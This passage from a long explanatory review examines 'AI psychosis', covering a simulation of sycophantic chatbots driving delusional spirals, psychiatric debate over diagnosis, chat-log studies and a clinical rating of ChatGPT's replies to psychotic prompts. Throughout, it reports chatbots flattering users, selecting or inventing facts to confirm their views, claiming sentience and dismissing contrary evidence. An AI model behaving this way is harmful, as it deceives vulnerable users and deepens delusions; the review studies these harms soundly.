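3. The chatbot reports one fact. With a probability that Chandra and colleagues call π, it is sycophantic and reports whatever would best support the opinion she has just stated, even if it has to invent it. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully.
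4. The user updates her belief and the next round begins.

The update is easiest to follow in odds:

new odds of the false answer = old odds × (chance of this reply if the false answer is right ÷ chance of this reply if the true answer is right)

At first the user believes that the chatbot is impartial, so each reply that supports the false answer multiplies the odds she gives that answer by 3/5 ÷ 2/5, or 1.5, and each reply that supports the true answer divides them by 1.5. Once the misleading replies outnumber the others by twelve, she is more than 99% sure of the false answer. Chandra and colleagues call this a "catastrophic delusional spiral". The chatbot in the model only picks the most pleasing reply in each round and has no goal of convincing her of anything.

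Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of eleven rates of sycophancy. With an impartial chatbot, catastrophic spirals were very rare. They became significantly more common even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic. When every reply was sycophantic, they occurred in half of all conversations, because the chatbot then confirmed whichever opinion the user happened to state first. A chatbot that invented facts at random, regardless of the user's opinion, also misled the user, but less often. As a rough guide to real chatbots, Chandra and colleagues cite measurements by Fanous and colleagues that put the rate of sycophancy between 50% and 70% in leading models.

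They first tried to remedy this by restricting the chatbot to true statements. Separately, they gave the user full knowledge of how a sycophantic chatbot works and had her estimate π as she went along.

| | User thinks the chatbot is impartial | User knows it may be sycophantic |
|---|---|---|
| **Chatbot may invent facts** | Spirals rise with π, to half of conversations | Far fewer; above the impartial baseline when π is 0.1 to 0.5 |
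| **Chatbot reports only true facts** | Fewer, but still rising with π | Few; above the baseline when π is 0.2 or more |

Both remedies reduced the problem but did not remove it. If the chatbot could invent facts, the informed user was safest when it was very sycophantic, because she soon noticed that it always agreed with her. Its bias was harder to detect when it kept to true facts.

### Misleading with the truth

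True statements can lead a careful reasoner to a false belief. In one example from Chandra and colleagues, a user worries that vaccines are dangerous. One day, a new study finds no link between vaccines and autism, and a child has a severe allergic reaction to a flu shot. A sycophantic chatbot that cannot lie will mention the allergic reaction rather than the study. This misleads her because she thinks the chatbot picked that fact at random.

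In the model, an impartial chatbot reports a fact that favours the false answer 40% of the time. A fully sycophantic but truthful chatbot chooses between two facts. If the user has just stated the false answer, it can report a fact that supports her answer whenever at least one of the two does, which has a probability of 1 − (3/5)², or 64%. If she has just stated the true answer, it reports a misleading fact only when both facts are misleading, which has a probability of (2/5)², or 16%.

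An undecided user states each answer half the time, so 40% of the facts she hears are misleading, the same share as with an impartial chatbot. As she starts to favour the false answer, she states it more often, and the share rises. Once she is about 71% sure of it, more than half of the facts she hears support it, although every fact is true. If she starts at 50%, hearing three more misleading replies than replies that support the true answer is enough to take her past that point. After that, the feedback tends to make her more sure of the false answer, although a run of contrary facts can still reverse this.

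A user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic can still be misled, but only rarely. Chandra and colleagues compare her to a judge who knows that a prosecutor chooses evidence strategically but can still be swayed by it. If she starts at even odds and correctly allows for every degree of sycophancy, she will reach 99% confidence in a falsehood in at most about one conversation in a hundred, averaged over those degrees. The high rates all occur with the user who thinks the chatbot is impartial. She reasons perfectly from that false assumption, which many real users may share.

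Real people also do worse than the informed user. Chandra and colleagues point out that Eugene Torres, the Manhattan accountant, came to suspect that his chatbot was flattering him and carried on anyway. So did Allan Brooks, who believed he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery.

The model does not include sleep, mood or drugs. It also leaves out husbands, newspapers and every other source that might correct the user, so it assumes the isolation that was so common in folie à deux. Most importantly, its user never becomes deluded in the psychiatric sense, because she would give up her belief if she got enough good evidence against it. The model can explain how someone becomes confident of something false, but not why they stay confident when a mathematician or a doctor shows them the error.

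### An illustration with seven replies

Hardly anyone starts out 50% sure of being a prophet, so this example, which uses invented numbers, starts lower. A man thinks there is a 1% chance (odds of 1 to 99) that he has a divine mission. He discusses it with a chatbot and takes each of its seven encouraging replies as doubling the odds.

After one reply the odds are 2 to 99, or about 2%. After four they are 16 to 99, or about 14%. After seven they are 128 to 99, or about 56%, so he now thinks it more likely than not that he has a mission. Seven more such replies would make him over 99% sure.

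All seven replies came from one program responding to what he had told it. If it would have encouraged him whether or not he had a mission, its replies are no evidence that he had one, and he should remain at 1%. Doubling the odds after each reply would be reasonable if seven strangers had each looked into the matter separately and each were twice as likely to encourage a real prophet as a false one.

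### Who is the second person?

The obvious weakness of the analogy is that a chatbot has no mind and so cannot be insane. Nielsen and Osler argue that the analogy attributes psychosis to a machine and ignores Lasègue and Falret's distinction between the insane partner and the merely absurd one. A user who ends up in a psychiatric ward is usually more than credulous, and so does not fit the second role. Nielsen and Osler conclude that the comparison may be "more figurative than accurate".

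The published patients would not have met the old DSM-IV criteria for shared psychotic disorder either. DSM-IV ruled out that diagnosis when a manic episode or drugs better explained the delusion. The Danish student's doctors diagnosed a manic episode, and the London man's doctors thought drugs were the more likely cause.

It is also unclear whether the user or the chatbot is the dominant partner. In folie à deux, the dominant partner, or primary, has the delusion first, and the secondary catches it. With chatbots, the user usually brings the idea. The Californian woman was already looking for an AI version of her brother when she asked ChatGPT to help find it. That would make her the primary and ChatGPT the secondary, passively going along with her. The analogy would then explain why nothing in the conversation stopped her, but not why she became ill.

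In other cases the chatbot supplied more of the content. ChatGPT told Torres that he was one of the "Breakers" and claimed to find a demonic symbol in a restaurant receipt. Sometimes the roles seem to change from one message to the next, as they did for the piano tuner. Folie simultanée is probably the closest of the old subtypes because the influence runs both ways, but it requires two people prone to psychosis.

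The delusions also differ in content. Persecutory delusions outnumbered grandiose ones by 30 to 13 in the newer cases that Arnone and colleagues reviewed, and by 46 to 8 in the older ones. Two relatives who live cut off from their neighbours may find it easy to agree that the neighbours are against them. In the press cases of chatbot-associated delusion, grandiosity is much more common.

Brosnahan and Lipińska (2026), in *Speaking to No One*, offer the fullest reply to these objections. They accept that a chatbot has no beliefs to share, but argue that it "does not need to believe in order to stabilise belief". In their account, the user supplies the belief, the interpretation and the emotion, while the chatbot supplies confirmation and keeps the story going. The two share the form of a relationship but no belief. This deals with the question of dominance fairly well, because neither side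 has to lead.

Brosnahan and Lipińska also explain why a chatbot's objections might fail where a person's would work. When a sister says she no longer believes in the conspiracy, she may be angry or upset, and she may leave, so her disagreement puts the relationship at risk. A chatbot can also refuse or correct the user, but it loses nothing and is just as friendly in the next message. They argue that users therefore tend to experience its resistance as procedural.

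Users may even absorb the chatbot's denials into the delusion. In a sample conversation that Brosnahan and Lipińska present as typical, the user feels understood, and the chatbot replies that it does not understand things the way people do. The user wonders whether there are things it is not allowed to say. When the chatbot mentions that it follows guidelines, the user concludes that somebody is restricting it. Brosnahan and Lipińska call this a double bind, a 1950s term for a situation in which someone receives two conflicting messages and cannot easily leave. Here, the chatbot denies that anyone is there but its attentive manner suggests otherwise, and leaving would feel like ending a friendship.

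This account fits the case of the Californian woman, who kept looking for her brother after ChatGPT told her that nobody could download his consciousness. But it is a philosophical argument, as Brosnahan and Lipińska make clear, and it risks explaining too much. If both a chatbot's agreement and its disagreement strengthen a delusion, no transcript could count against the theory. The most testable part is the claim that disclaimers often fail. Researchers could vary how often a chatbot reminds users that it is a program and measure whether they come to believe in it less.

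Nielsen and Osler reject the name folie à deux but keep much of the idea. They argue that people keep their sense of what is real partly through others, who see the same world from a different position and sometimes object. A chatbot has no position of its own, so a user can feel they are sharing a world with someone while moving further into a private one. Nielsen and Osler call this "existential drift". It differs from Morrin's epistemic drift because it changes the person's whole sense of reality, not only particular beliefs. It need not amount to psychosis.

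Both sides of this dispute agree that the chatbot does not express doubt as a sceptical friend would. They disagree about whether it is also a partner in the delusion. Chat logs, which researchers have begun to study in larger numbers, could help settle that. For each element of a finished delusion, such as the mission, the enemies or the special name, a reader could note whether the user or the chatbot mentioned it first and whether the other took it up. If nearly everything came from the user, the chatbot was an agreeable audience. If users regularly adopted ideas that the chatbot had introduced, and became surer of them over the following days, "partner" would be a fair description. Even then, researchers could not tell from the logs whether the user would have fallen ill without a chatbot, and psychiatrists never settled the same question about the wives and sisters in the older cases.

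## The view that many cases are not psychosis

Sceptics suspect that many people whom the press describes as having "AI psychosis" are credulous rather than insane. Lasègue and Falret thought the same of the second person in a folie à deux. The sceptics argue that a strange belief is not enough for a diagnosis, and that some of these beliefs look more like religion than illness. They also object to the label, which people now apply to almost any trouble involving a chatbot.

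### Mania, delusional disorder or neither

Most of the cases reported in the press involve no hallucinations or disordered thought, which is a good reason to doubt that these people have schizophrenia. But delusions alone are enough for a psychotic disorder, so anyone who argues that these cases are not psychosis has to show that the beliefs were not delusions.

*Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* suggests that the label covers four kinds of case. Some people have a psychotic illness such as schizophrenia, and AI merely appears in their delusions. Others are vulnerable, and AI-related stress brings on psychosis. Some have a mood disorder, such as mania, with delusions about AI. The rest have overvalued ideas that a sycophantic chatbot has reinforced, and are not psychotic. Existing reports rarely contain enough information to distinguish the four.

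Mania is the easiest to recognise, because the patient's speech, sleep and energy change along with the beliefs. Shah and Morrin thought schizophrenia unlikely in the London man because his mood symptoms were prominent, the illness began just after he took drugs, and he kept recovering after he stopped an antipsychotic. They could not exclude bipolar disorder, because that would require watching for another manic episode without drugs.

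People with delusional disorder can often still work and run a household. The disorder is rare, affecting about 0.2% of the population according to the DSM-5-TR estimate given in Palo Alto University's *What is Delusional Disorder?*. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* doubts that the diagnosis fits the chatbot cases, because the beliefs are often bizarre and people's lives are severely disrupted, and suggests schizophrenia as a better comparison. But mania can also severely disrupt people's lives, and bizarreness is a poor guide. Joseph Pierre, the psychiatrist who led the Californian case report, points out in *Delusions, Conspiracies, and False Beliefs* (2026) that psychiatrists agree poorly on how bizarre a belief is. Their ratings depend on what they themselves find plausible.

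An overvalued idea is an unreasonable and lasting belief whose holder can still admit it may be wrong. For example, a woman might be nearly certain that her chatbot has chosen her as its spokeswoman. If she admits when pressed that she could be imagining it, she has an overvalued idea, but a delusion is more likely if she says no evidence could change her mind.

Pierre also writes about "delusion-like beliefs", which resemble delusions at first but not on closer inspection. Conspiracy theories are a common example. He once admitted a young methamphetamine user whose main symptom seemed to be a belief in government conspiracies. The patient told him to look at the website Infowars. Pierre found all the same claims there and concluded that the young man was repeating what he had read.

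| Condition | The belief | What else a clinician would expect |
|---|---|---|
| Mania with delusions | Fixed, often grandiose | Raised energy, little need for sleep, fast speech; the delusion comes and goes with the mood |
| Delusional disorder | Fixed for at least a month | Few other symptoms; daily life often continues |
| Schizophrenia | Fixed, on any theme | Usually hallucinations, disorganised speech or negative symptoms as well |
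| Overvalued idea | Strong, but the person can admit doubt | Sometimes another disorder, such as anorexia or hypochondriasis |
| Delusion-like belief | Sometimes very firm, but usually about the world and not the believer | Other believers, and often a website or video as the source |

### How the person believes it

Pierre pays more attention to how patients hold a belief than to its content. He looks at their conviction, preoccupation and emotional investment, and at whether they act on the belief. Many people say they believe in angels, but they don't think about angels all day or rearrange their lives around them, and they admit some doubt if he presses them.

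These four signs can mislead. In 2016 a man drove from North Carolina to a pizzeria in Washington and fired shots there because he had read that politicians were running a paedophile ring on the premises. He was convinced, preoccupied and ready to act, but as far as anyone knows he was not psychotic. Pierre thinks the missing sign was self-reference. Patients with paranoid delusions believe they themselves are the target, whereas this man believed that children were in danger.

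Self-reference is particularly useful in the chatbot cases. "AI is becoming conscious" is a claim about the world, but "it became conscious because of me" is about the speaker. In *Forensic Psychiatry versus the Varieties of Delusion-Like Belief* (2020), Pierre makes the same distinction with religion. Many people expect the Messiah to return, but a man who believes he is the Messiah will struggle to find anyone who agrees.

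Clinicians can use distress and loss of function to judge how urgently someone needs help, but these are weaker evidence of a delusion. A person may be elated while believing something absurd, and heartbreak can keep a sane person off work for weeks.

Even trained clinicians disagree about delusions. Pierre cites studies in which their agreement averaged 0.69 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, though it varied widely between studies. Rahman and colleagues later reported near-perfect agreement when clinicians sorted twelve written cases into delusions, obsessions and "extreme overvalued beliefs", a term they propose for violent or fanatical convictions that a group shares. Pierre objects that these cases were easy to sort because the deluded people also heard voices or had other obvious symptoms. Clinicians would probably agree less about chatbot users whose only symptom is the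 belief.

### Spiritual experience and spiritual delusion

*Delusions of Possession and Religious Coping in Schizophrenia* cites an estimate that 20–60% of patients with psychosis report delusions with religious content. The range is wide partly because researchers do not agree on what counts as religious. *Religious psychopathology* adds that many people now hold traditional religious ideas outside any traditional religion, and call themselves spiritual but not religious. Such patients may have no congregation, which makes it harder to judge a belief by whether their congregation would accept it.

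Clinicians have proposed several ways to tell a spiritual experience from a psychotic one. *Spirituality and Psychiatry* summarises a 1991 proposal by Greenberg and Witztum. They thought psychotic episodes were more intense than ordinary religious experiences, often terrified and preoccupied the person, involved special messages from religious figures, and came with a decline in social life.

Lindahl, Cooper and colleagues (2020), in *Progress or Pathology?*, review later proposals, including a list by Menezes and Moreira-Almeida of nine signs that an experience is spiritual and not psychotic:

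- It causes no suffering.
- The person can still function.
- It is brief and happens only occasionally.
- The person can question whether it was real.
- It fits the person's culture.
- The person has no other mental disorder.
- The person has some control over it.
- It leads to personal growth over time.
- It is directed towards other people.

Some of these signs work badly for grandiose delusions. The Danish student was elated rather than suffering, at least at first, and his wish to protect Europe was directed towards other people. A clinician who relied on those two signs would have missed his illness. His inability to question his mission and the fact that nobody else had heard of the Herd were more informative. Lindahl and colleagues add that nobody has established which signs are necessary or sufficient, and that few studies have tested them by following people over time.

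They instead interviewed 60 Western Buddhist meditators who had been through difficult experiences and 32 meditation experts. Buddhist teachers expect some distress as part of progress, so they don't take distress alone as a sign that a student is ill. Many cared less about whether an experience was religious or pathological than about whether the student needed help. One was wary of calling an experience normal "if the wheels are starting to fall off".

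The DSM has covered such cases since its fourth edition, which introduced the category "Religious or Spiritual Problem" for people who need help but do not have a disorder. *Spontaneous Spiritual Awakenings* cites studies in which people in a "spiritual emergency", a spiritual crisis that overwhelms them, differed from people with psychosis in their degree of poverty of speech. That finding is of little use for chatbot cases, because someone who writes hundreds of pages to a program does not have poverty of speech but may well be manic.

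### Groups that believe in awakened AI

Some users now belong to online groups whose members believe that chatbots are conscious or divine. Diagnostic manuals don't count a belief as a delusion if the person's subculture accepts it, and this exemption might apply to these users.

For *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, the software engineer Adele Lopez looked through hundreds, possibly thousands, of Reddit accounts. She had expected to study psychosis but soon decided it was the wrong category. She found people posting on behalf of chatbot personas that claimed to be sentient and wrote constantly about spirals and recursion. CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, another version of her survey, calls this ideology "quasi-religious", and The Week's *Spiralism is the new cult AI users are falling into* describes an internet subculture built on it. Lopez thought most users' relationships with these personas were unhealthy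 but few involved psychosis. However, she could not examine anyone, and posts reveal little about how their writers sleep or speak.

A post may not reveal what its writer believes. *From chatbots to astral intelligences* (Treasure, 2025) describes the Order of the Vermillion Star, a group devoted to a goddess called Leilan. She emerged from a "glitch token", a string of text that made an early GPT model behave strangely. On its website, the group calls the project "visionary fiction" but insists that the awe people feel is real. Treasure found it hard to judge how serious the devotees were, or whether all of them existed.

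Other spiritual uses of chatbots do not resemble delusion. *Divination by Prompt* (2026) draws on more than 23,000 posts and comments from the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu, and on interviews with 32 users and professional diviners. Users asked chatbots to tell their fortunes, then repeated the question or tried another model to check the answer. This suggests doubt that deluded people usually lack, although someone could also repeat a question until they get an answer they like.

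*Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (Pollak, Morrin and Shanahan, 2026) cites polls in which about 10% of adults thought AI was already conscious. If the belief is that common, it cannot count as a delusion by itself. It also does not identify who comes to harm. According to *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), all 19 users in a study of harmful conversations treated the chatbot as sentient, but so do many people who come to no harm.

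These groups weaken Pierre's Messiah test, which might otherwise settle the harder cases because people can easily share a belief in awakened AI but not a belief that one of them is its chosen prophet. A traditional church has room for only one Messiah, but every member of an AI group can have a private chatbot that calls its user a "spark bearer". Members can accept each other's titles without giving up their own, so even a self-referential belief can find a friendly audience.

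Psychiatrists have met this problem before with "gang stalking", the belief that secret groups are watching and harassing the believer, and sometimes controlling their mind. Pierre considers the individual beliefs textbook paranoid delusions, yet as many as one person in 250 may hold them, and believers support each other online. Few psychiatrists would say that patients stopped being ill when they found this support.

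The exemption exists because no illness is needed to explain a belief that someone learned from their community. A woman may believe that God answers prayers because her parents and church taught her so. But if she concluded alone, after four sleepless nights, that God had made her queen of Europe, and then found a forum that agreed, the forum does not explain the belief. So a clinician should ask whether the group or the belief came first. In an AI group, either could have come first, because some members may have read about awakened chatbots before they tried to awaken one.

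People in religious groups also tend to form such beliefs slowly and with other people. Pollak and colleagues draw on the anthropologist Tanya Luhrmann, who found that members of charismatic churches need months of practice to experience God's voice as coming from outside themselves. A chatbot provides the other side of the conversation immediately, and no pastor or fellow worshipper is there to notice if something goes wrong. These differences weaken the comparison with an established faith, though they don't make the resulting belief a delusion.

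Because it is becoming harder to judge whether a belief is shared, Pollak and colleagues suggest that psychiatrists may have to define delusions more by their effect on a person's life than by their content. That would suit the Buddhist teachers' approach. Oddly, though, the same belief could then count as a delusion in a man who loses his job over it but not in a man who doesn't need to work. Loss of function seems a better test of who needs help than of who is deluded.

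### A man who followed signs on his phone

One of Treasure's cases shows how hard it can be to judge whether someone is psychotic. A British father whom she calls William became interested in spirituality after YouTube recommended a video about near-death experiences. He clicked on it, and YouTube recommended more. He took these recommendations, and the times his phone stopped working, as messages from some force behind the screen.

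After a holiday abroad had used up his annual leave, he saw an advertisement for another destination and took it as a sign that he should go there. His employer refused him unpaid leave, so he quit and went anyway. Nothing spiritually significant happened, which confused him. When Treasure met him in a café, he was looking to his phone for signs about what to do next.

Treasure presents her cases as spiritual beliefs without signs of psychosis, but a clinician would hesitate to agree in William's case. His belief is plainly self-referential, because he thinks the messages are for him. He lost a great deal by acting on it. He kept looking for signs after one had failed him, which suggests strong conviction.

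On the other hand, many people share the general idea, and spiritual influencers on YouTube and TikTok routinely tell viewers that they were meant to see a video. Treasure describes confusion but no terror, and William could sit in a café and give a coherent account of himself. Plenty of people also leave a job to travel for reasons their employers consider weak.

The diagnosis depends mostly on the missing information. A clinician would ask William whether the advertisement could have been a coincidence, perhaps because he had just been looking at holidays online. If he agreed that it could, he would have an idea of reference or an overvalued idea. If he rejected the possibility whatever evidence he was shown, he might have a delusion of reference. The clinician would also ask about his sleep and energy. Sleeping three hours a night and still feeling boundless energy would point to mania,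 and the trip would then look like reckless behaviour.

Going only by Treasure's account, William seems more likely to have an overvalued idea than a delusion. He could still use help, since he has lost his income and is about to make his next decision in the same way.

### A label for too many things

In the Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?*, John Torous, a Boston psychiatrist who specialises in psychosis, recalls that the first news stories led him to expect a wave of patients at his clinic, but it never came. He thinks people now say "AI psychosis" whenever AI is involved at all, which makes it harder to find anyone whom a chatbot really has made ill.

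Torous and two colleagues propose asking what role the chatbot played. It is a catalyst if it sets off symptoms in someone who has never been psychotic, and an amplifier if it worsens an existing illness. It is a co-author if it helps develop the delusion and encourages the person to act on it. Torous's example is a British teenager who broke into Windsor Castle in 2021 to kill the Queen, after a chatbot had gone along with his claim to be an assassin. The chatbot is an object if the delusion is about the chatbot itself.

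Torous considers the catalyst role very rare and the other roles more common. The psychiatrist Keith Sakata takes a similar view in *Chatbots may not be causing psychosis, but they’re probably making it worse*, where he describes people who bring an early delusion to a chatbot, which then confirms it.

Torous notes that people are not coming to hospital saying that AI caused their illness, but few deluded people would say so even if it were true, because they don't think they are ill. The Danish student did mention ChatGPT, and the staff left it out of his records. Still, a specialist who was expecting a wave of cases would probably have noticed a large one.

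Nina Vasan, a psychiatrist at Stanford University, has warned in WIRED against naming a disorder too early. Once doctors have a name for something, they tend to look for it, as the Slovenian psychiatrists apparently did with Schneider's symptoms. People also apply the name to those whom no doctor has seen. *Social (Cult)ure*, an article in the student newspaper The Link, describes the followers of "Robotheism", a movement that worships AI, as "actually suffering from AI psychosis". Some of them may be psychotic, but following this religion does not show that they are.

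### Detention, and harm without a diagnosis

The clinical reports show that some cases are more than odd beliefs. Doctors detained two of the four patients. The London man was psychotic by any ordinary definition. He was so disinhibited that his doctors feared he would accidentally hurt himself or someone else, and he understood his condition too poorly to decide about admission for himself.

These reports are consistent with the sceptics' view, because the sceptics doubt many of the cases but not all. Patients who reach a hospital are the most likely to be psychotic. Most of the people in Lopez's Reddit threads may be well, or at least not deluded.

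But people can come to harm without a psychotic illness, as the pizzeria shooting shows. Olisaeloka and colleagues describe a man with no previous diagnosis who used ChatGPT for his son's homework and spent the next three weeks convinced that he had invented a groundbreaking formula. He became anxious and paranoid, slept badly and lost his appetite. A strict clinician might call his belief an overvalued idea, but that label would not have eased his symptoms. In other accounts, people lost jobs and relationships, and some reports link such beliefs to stalking and domestic abuse.

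The diagnosis matters for treatment. Torous imagines a person who is developing schizophrenia and believes that a chatbot has supernatural powers. Taking the chatbot away would probably not stop the illness. But someone with an overvalued idea about a formula might recover after a few nights' sleep and an hour discussing it with a mathematician.

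## Whether a chatbot's replies strengthen a delusion

Suppose a man believes that God has chosen him to end all wars, and his chatbot tells him he is right. The four views make different predictions about what happens to his belief.

| View | Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots only add content | The story changes, but he becomes no surer than his illness would have made him | His certainty depends on how the chatbot replies |
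| Chatbots feed ideas of reference | He becomes surer that the message is for him, especially if the reply uses details of his life | Impersonal agreement has the same effect |
| The chatbot is a partner in the delusion | His statements and the chatbot's push each other further | His statements follow their own course whatever the chatbot writes |
| Many cases are not psychosis | He becomes overconfident, as anyone might, but can still change his mind | His belief stays fixed after the agreement stops and good contrary evidence arrives |

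A full test would record what the chatbot wrote and measure how firmly the person held the belief before and after reading it. Chat logs and tests of chatbots provide only the chatbot's replies. Experiments on people have measured both replies and belief, but not in people with psychosis. Much of the other literature is theoretical. Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026) included 119 articles in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, but only seven were mainly about AI psychosis, and the reviewers describe that group as heavily conceptual.

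### Praise and claims of sentience in the chat logs

The largest published set of logs comes from 19 people who said that using a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. A Stanford-led team collected 391,562 messages from 4,761 conversations for *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. The participants came from a public survey, referrals by journalists, and the Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots. The model was GPT-4o in 81% of the cases where the team could identify it, and GPT-5 in about 12%.

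The researchers read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes, each for something a message might do, such as declare love or dismiss evidence. A language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, then scored each message against the codes. In 37.5% of its messages, the chatbot attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. In 21.2%, it claimed or implied that it was sentient. Users expressed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages.

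These percentages are probably too high. Human raters checked 280 randomly drawn items, ten for each code. Gemini had marked the behaviour as present in 49 of them, but a majority of the human raters found it in only 25. The paper's summary figure for sycophancy is also hard to interpret. It is given as "more than 70%" of chatbot messages in one place and "more than 80%" in another, and it includes replies that only summarise what the user wrote, which good therapists also do.

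Some individual logs reveal more than the averages. One user believed they had invented a way to travel faster than light, and the chatbot compared them to Einstein. Another came to believe they could see into the future, based on the chatbot's mistaken explanation of physics. When this user decided to alert space agencies, the chatbot flattered them. A third discussed AI sentience and cited articles and other people's accounts as evidence against it. The chatbot dismissed the evidence and persuaded the user that they were in danger for discovering "something they have worked very hard to suppress".

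In the second case, the chatbot supplied the error the belief rested on, and in the third, it argued against the kind of evidence that might have helped. Both cases fit the idea of the chatbot as a partner better than the idea that it only adds new details to an old delusion. But they are two people out of 19, and the paper's summaries of them are only a few sentences long.

The team also found that conversations continued, on average, more than twice as long after a message in which either side expressed romantic interest as after other messages. They also continued longer after the chatbot claimed to be sentient or attributed grand significance to the user. The team accounted for how far into the conversation each message came.

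This could mean that such messages keep people talking, or equally that users who are already absorbed prompt them and would have stayed anyway. In the three messages after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot's odds of doing the same were about seven times the usual level, and its odds of claiming sentience were about four times the usual level. So users do influence what the chatbot writes. Longer conversations are also not necessarily more delusional, since users made delusional statements less often than usual just after expressing romantic interest.

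The researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusions, so they have no comparison group and can't tell whether deluded users receive more praise than other users. Thousands of contented users may also have received replies from GPT-4o that called their business plans historic. The view that chatbots only add content to delusions is compatible with any amount of praise, as long as the praise has no effect on the illness.

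### Which side influences the other

In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, much of the same team (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) tried to measure the effect of the replies. They analysed 390,447 messages from 19 people's chatbot conversations. These were apparently the same 19 people, so the results are not independent support for the first study. A language model labelled every message according to whether it endorsed a delusion. It labelled 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' messages as doing so.

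The chatbots therefore endorsed delusions almost twice as often as the users did, but this does not mean that the chatbots started them. A user may write "go on", which contains no delusion, and get back three delusional paragraphs.

Mehta and colleagues used an idea from the economist Clive Granger to separate the two directions. Suppose a researcher wants to predict whether a user's next message will be delusional, and already knows which of the user's earlier messages were. If also knowing which of the chatbot's messages were delusional improves the prediction, the chatbot's messages "Granger-cause" the user's. The term can be misleading, because one thing can help to predict another without causing it.

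In their model, each delusional message gives a push to later messages, and the push then fades. For either speaker:

log-odds of a delusional message = speaker's usual level + what remains of the other side's pushes + what remains of the speaker's own pushes

Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, so adding to them multiplies the odds. Each push loses half its force over a fixed number of the recipient's turns (its half-life). If new delusional messages arrive before earlier pushes have faded, the effects add up.

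| Influence | Initial strength (log-odds) | Half-life in turns | Average over the logs (log-odds) | Average effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 | × 1.3 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 | × 1.5 |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 | × 1.5 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 | × 3.0 |

A user's delusional message strongly affects the chatbot, but most of that effect is gone within a turn or two. The chatbot's effect on the user starts weaker but lasts longer. By far the largest average influence is that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel, which keeps turning after someone sets it in motion.

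They then refitted the model without the chatbot's influence on the user. This version, in which the chatbot only echoes the user, fitted the logs much worse, by more than chance could plausibly explain. This is the most direct evidence so far that the replies make a difference.

The size of the effect is more modest. According to the model, a typical user has about a 5% chance of writing a delusional message when neither side has written one recently, and the chatbot's average influence would raise that to about 7%. For about one user message in seven, the chatbot's accumulated influence was strong enough to raise the chance to 12% or more.

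Even this may be an overstatement. The language model that labelled each message was also given the three messages before it. If the chatbot had just written about cosmic missions, the model would have been more likely to label an ambiguous reply such as "yes, I can feel it now" as delusional. That would make the chatbot appear to influence the user even if it didn't. Most human raters also disagreed with the model on about a third of the user messages it labelled delusional.

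These mistakes could also make the chatbot appear to influence the user when it doesn't. If some of the user's labels are wrong, the chatbot's labels become a second, rough measure of how delusional the conversation is, and they would improve the prediction even if the chatbot had no influence. The test attributes any such improvement to the chatbot because it assumes that the user's earlier labels capture the user's state. A night without sleep could also affect a whole evening's messages in a way that yes-or-no labels capture poorly.

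Mehta and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits, including that the labels describe what people wrote and not how firmly they believed it. A user might repeat a belief more often because the chatbot is willing to talk about it, without becoming more convinced of it. But spending more time on a belief is still a bad sign, because preoccupation helps distinguish a delusion from a harmless odd belief.

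### Clinicians rate ChatGPT's answers

In *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* (JAMA Psychiatry, 2026), Shen, Hamati and colleagues tested how a chatbot responds to psychotic statements in general, which logs from people who came to harm cannot show. They wrote 79 statements that a person with psychosis might type, based on a standard interview for people at risk of the illness. For each one, they wrote a control prompt of similar length and structure without the psychotic content. As an invented example, "I have worked out how to end all wars and must tell the president tonight" might be paired with "I have worked out how to finish the report and must tell my manager tonight".

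On 28 and 29 August 2025, the researchers gave all 158 prompts, each in a fresh session, to three versions of ChatGPT: the free one, the paid default at the time (GPT-5 Auto) and the previous paid default (GPT-4o). Two clinicians rated the 474 replies as completely appropriate, somewhat appropriate or completely inappropriate, without knowing which version had written them. When their ratings differed by one step, the researchers used the more favourable one.

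All three versions did much worse on the psychotic prompts. With the free version, the odds of a less appropriate rating were about 26 times as high for psychotic prompts as for control prompts. With GPT-5 Auto, they were about 8.5 times as high. Psychiatric News' *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* (2026) gives 43 and nine instead, because it uses figures from a second analysis that looked at each version separately.

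Headlines reported the first figure as "26 times more likely", which is wrong because odds are not probabilities. If, to take an invented figure, 5% of the replies to control prompts had fallen short, an odds ratio of 26 would mean that about 58% of the replies to psychotic prompts did, and a ratio of 8.5 would mean about 31%. The free version did worse by either measure, and most people use it. Amandeep Jutla, a psychiatrist and the study's senior author, told Dolan (2026), in *ChatGPT’s free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately*, that OpenAI had reported 900 million users but only 50 million subscribers.

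In an exploratory analysis of Shen and colleagues' dataset, chatbots gave worse replies to prompts that were grandiose or disorganised than to prompts with other delusional ideas. One likely reason is that a grandiose statement can pass for ambition. A chatbot trained to be encouraging has an obvious reply to someone who plans to change the world, but not to someone who thinks the neighbours are poisoning him. The dataset contains only 15 grandiose prompts, so the finding needs to be replicated.

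A reply can be inappropriate without strengthening a delusion. The clinicians could see whether a prompt was psychotic, and a good answer to a psychotic prompt has to do more than a good answer to an ordinary one: it should recognise the problem, avoid reinforcing it, convey urgency and suggest where to get help. A reply that politely changed the subject could be rated less appropriate without endorsing anything. The researchers plan to rate these elements separately. Until then, the study is good evidence that ChatGPT responded badly to psychotic statements in August 2025, and weaker evidence about how often it agreed with them.

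Jutla also said that GPT-4o and GPT-5 did equally badly, but the study did not establish this. The odds ratios were about 14 for GPT-4o and 9 for GPT-5 Auto, with margins of error so wide that GPT-5 might have been much better or slightly worse. Jutla thinks single prompts probably understate the problem, because the cases that alarmed psychiatrists involved very long conversations.

### Newer chatbots in old conversations

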